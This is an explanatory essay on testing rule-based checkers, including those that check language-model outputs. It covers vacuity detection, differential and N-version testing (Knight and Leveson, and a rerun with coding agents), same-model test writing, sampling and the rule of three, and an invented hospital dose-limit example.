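A rule can pass every case because its condition is never true. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM published a way to detect these vacuous passes in hardware verification. They reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The 20% figure comes from the team's own experience with hardware, so it may not hold for checks on language models.

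Their method asks whether some part of a formula makes no difference to the result. To find out, a program replaces that part with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and checks again. Take this rule from the shop:

if a refund is over €100, then a manager approved it.

The hardest conclusion to satisfy is one that is always false:

if a refund is over €100, then false.

This version holds only when no refund is over €100. Suppose the shop runs it on last month's 5,000 refunds. If it fails 40 times, the original rule tested whether those 40 refunds were approved. If it never fails, the original rule passed all 5,000 without testing any approval.

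The second result is a good reason to check the large refunds. In the earlier example, a refund of €180 went out as two payments of €90. If the shop's software splits every large refund like this, the rule will never apply, and the vacuity test will reveal the problem even though each verdict looks normal on its own.

When a rule does apply, the method of Beer and colleagues also produces an example, which here might be a refund of €150 with a manager's approval. A person can read the example and decide whether the rule worked as intended.

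Software can do some of this before a rule goes into use. Mondl and colleagues built a system for medical records that rejects rules its analysis finds vacuous or contradictory. They also counted how many actions each rule blocked in their recordings. The rules about confirming an action and restating the patient's identity each blocked 416 actions, while the rule that requires an allergy check before medication blocked three.

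Three blocks may be the right number, but we can't know that from the count alone. The count leaves out the times when a rule applied and the agent obeyed it, so a low count could mean that the agent behaved well or that the rule hardly ever applied. It would be better to record both how often each rule applied and how often it blocked the agent. Counts of how often a rule applied are also useful from the first day, whereas a firing-rate chart needs a normal period for comparison.

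Vacuity detection is much weaker when a rule applies to only some of the cases it should. For example, HAIMEDA's safety rule would not look vacuous if some reports contained its keywords.

### Comparing two programs

In differential testing, two programs that should give the same answers run on the same inputs, and a person studies the disagreements. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance, so the test can cover millions of inputs. Each disagreement means that at least one program is wrong or that the specification allows two readings. Comparing Nanoda with Lean's kernel exposed several faults in the kernel.

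Agreement is harder to interpret, because both programs may contain the same mistake. Engineers once hoped this would be very rare if separate teams wrote the programs. If each of two programs fails on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, all from the same specification. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

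The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

To work out how often programs should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate. If P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, then under independence

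probability that two or more fail = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Their figures imply about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were far worse than the average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. Given their separate failure rates, we would expect less than one shared failure if the programs failed independently. The researchers counted a joint failure even if the two programs gave different wrong results, so comparing their outputs might still have revealed some of these errors.

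### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. One such fault arose when students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

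Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, so the programs went wrong in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the programs failed on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Another possibility is that compilers and tests remove careless, individual slips and leave the subtle faults that people share. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped them correct.

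The experiment used students, small programs and a single problem. Knight and Leveson said that their result doesn't make multiple versions useless, only less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the same specification and tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

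| Result on a million inputs | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail by chance | about 126 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by different companies' agents.

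Other disagreements arose because the specification was unclear about which of two angles to compare. Differential testing is useful here even if neither program has a bug, because it shows the author which sentence to rewrite.

Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs, with the majority deciding each result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The vote didn't help when two members of a group shared the geometry mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

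A second checker is worth having, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it seems. Where possible, the second checker should take its facts from a different source.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

Programmers now often ask a model to write a program and then ask the same model for tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well this works when the program is wrong. They collected faulty programs from five models, all small or older, and had the same models write tests under different conditions.

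Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not eliminate the difference.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was above 95% in nearly every condition, so it does not explain the difference. Tests written from the description detected the fault more often than the others, even though they were often less likely to run into it. This is probably because a model that has seen the faulty program tends to write down the program's wrong result as the expected one. For example, if a program wrongly gives a refund on day 31, the test may require a refund on day 31.

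Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose hard-to-find faults, but other recent studies also found low rates. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received a description of the correct behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault.

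*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from faulty code, the tests' coverage was only weakly linked to their success at finding bugs, so high coverage is little reassurance for such tests.

Whoever tests a checker should write the tests from the original policy before looking at the rules. This applies to people too, since someone who has just read "more than 12 months" in a rule may not remember that the handbook said "12 months or more".

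### Sampling the outputs that passed

Unlike the tests so far, sampling doesn't require anyone to think of a fault or build a second program. A person who knows the subject reads a random selection of the outputs that the checker passed and counts the wrong ones.

If the reader finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. Let p be the share of passed outputs that are wrong. The probability that n random outputs contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

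(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Outputs read, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong outputs this allows in 10,000 |
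|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A hundred clean outputs are therefore compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

When a test does find errors, the checker's true error rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. HAIMEDA's text patterns caught 83% of invented values in 100 runs. A standard calculation, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 74% to 89%, so the patterns could be missing anywhere from one invented value in nine to one in four.

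Even a small sample can show that a checker has stopped working. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, about 1% of the passed answers were wrong while the checker worked and 5% once it had stopped. A reader who checks 100 passed answers would expect to find about one error if the checker was working and five if it had stopped. If it had stopped, the chance of finding no errors would be only 0.6%.

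The calculation assumes that the reader notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who sees a report of no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the reader notices only half of the errors, a clean sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6% instead of 3%.

A random sample may also contain few of the cases that matter most. If 1 answer in 100 concerns a child, a sample of 100 will contain about one such answer. It is better to sample the dangerous cases separately. The outputs that the checker rejected also need their own sample, because a sample of passed outputs can't reveal false rejects.

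Sampling can't establish very low error rates. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion uses would take three billion uses without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that this rules out statistical proof for life-critical software. They add that combining several programs doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

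### Keeping a checker correct

A checker that passes every test today can be wrong next month. Each fact in a rule should therefore have a record of where it came from, who is responsible for it and when someone must check it again. For the shop, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Customers can return items within 14 days |
| Source | Customer terms, section 3, version of 1 March |
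| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Expiry date | 1 September |
| Depends on | The fields "purchase date" and "refund" in the order database |

The owner should be a job rather than a named person, because people leave or go on holiday. Oregon's influenza alert stayed off for two winters when one analyst was away. On the expiry date, the owner has to open the source and compare it with the rule. The rule should keep running in the meantime, because switching it off automatically creates the silent failure the date was meant to prevent.

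If a hospital reviews each rule every six months, an outdated fact can survive for six months at most, and for about three on average. These reviews take time, and a hospital with 200 rules would have to do about eight a week. The case for expiry dates rests on faults like the amiodarone code and the MELD formula rather than on experiments, so it is uncertain how much they help in practice.

The source entry also makes a rule easier to check. Mondl and colleagues label each rule with the policy section or line of code it came from. When a section changes, a reviewer can find every rule that depends on it.

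Between reviews, the owner can send a known-bad input through the live system at regular intervals and raise an alarm if the checker accepts it. In Boston, a daily test with a fictional 2-year-old who had never had a lead test would have revealed the fault after one day instead of 850. The input has to be realistic. A test patient created in 2008 would have had the old code for amiodarone, so the thyroid alert would have kept firing for that patient while it missed new patients. The test should create a new patient each time using the current drug list.

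All the tests should also run again after any change in a connected system, such as a software upgrade, a new model or a renamed field. Some mismatches are easy to detect automatically. Mondl and colleagues give their software a list of the fields that each request contains, and the software checks the rules against this list when it loads the rules. If someone changed the field name "refund" to "repayment" in the list, a rule that still used "refund" would produce an error when it loaded. Staged release limits the damage if the tests miss something.

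Finally, the team has to decide what happens when the checker can't reach a verdict. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each compared a pair of programs. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red, because a stopped train is usually safe. On the Airbus A310, it disconnected the system that controlled the wings' slats and flaps, and the crew could continue with backup procedures. Failing closed is reasonable only if there is a safe way to stop or carry on without the system. The team should write down the choice for each rule and test it by removing something the checker needs, such as its table of limits.

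### Testing a dose limit

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to advise nurses on doses of a painkiller, here called drug A. A checker finds the dose in the model's advice, works out the daily total and applies three rules:

- An adult's daily total must be less than 3,000 mg.
- A child's daily total must be less than 60 mg per kilogram of body weight.
- The daily total for a patient with kidney disease must be less than 1,500 mg.

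The drug, the limits and all the results below are invented. The hospital's team runs the tests in order and fixes each fault before starting the next test.

| Test | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 200 planted overdoses and 200 correct doses | The checker catches 170 overdoses and flags 8 correct doses | Brittle pattern: it doesn't recognise doses in grams, and it flags warnings such as "never give 5,000 mg in a day" |
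| 20 small changes to the rules | The 400 test cases detect 18 of the changes | Specification error: the rule says "less than 3,000 mg" and the handbook says "no more than 3,000 mg" |
| Vacuity test on 20,000 pieces of advice | The kidney rule never applied | Rule that no longer runs: the records system has renamed the field for kidney disease |
| Second checker, written from the handbook | The two checkers disagree on 90 pieces of advice | Translation error: the first checker reads a weight in pounds as kilograms |
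| A pharmacist reads 300 pieces of advice that passed | 3 are wrong | Coverage gap: no variable records that a patient also takes a cold remedy containing drug A |
| Review on the expiry date | The manufacturer cut the adult limit to 2,500 mg four months ago | Stale fact |
| An hourly request for 10,000 mg | One night the checker accepts it | Bug: the table of limits failed to load, and the program treated a missing limit as no limit |

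One of the two changes that the 400 cases did not detect replaced "less than 3,000" with "at most 3,000". It went undetected because no case used exactly 3,000 mg. When the team added one, the checker blocked a dose that the handbook allows. The other change deleted the kidney rule, and no verdict changed because none of the invented patients had kidney disease. That led the team to ask whether the rule had ever applied to real patients.

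The fault with pounds could have harmed a child. A 44-pound child weighs 20 kg, so the limit should be 20 × 60 = 1,200 mg a day, but the checker used 44 × 60 = 2,640 mg. Of the 90 disagreements, 70 came from this fault and 20 from mistakes in the second checker.

Both checkers used the adult limit of 3,000 mg, so comparing them could not show that it was out of date. The planted overdoses and the pharmacist's reading didn't reveal this either, because the testers and the pharmacist relied on the same handbook. The owner found the new limit in the manufacturer's current instructions.

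After the last failure, the team changed the checker to fail closed. If it can't find a limit, it now holds the advice and sends it to the pharmacist on duty, so a nurse may wait a few minutes for an answer.

The pharmacist then reads another 300 pieces of advice that passed and finds no errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% could still be wrong, or about 200 of the 20,000 that the model gives each month. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the pharmacist would have to read about 3,000 without finding an error, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.
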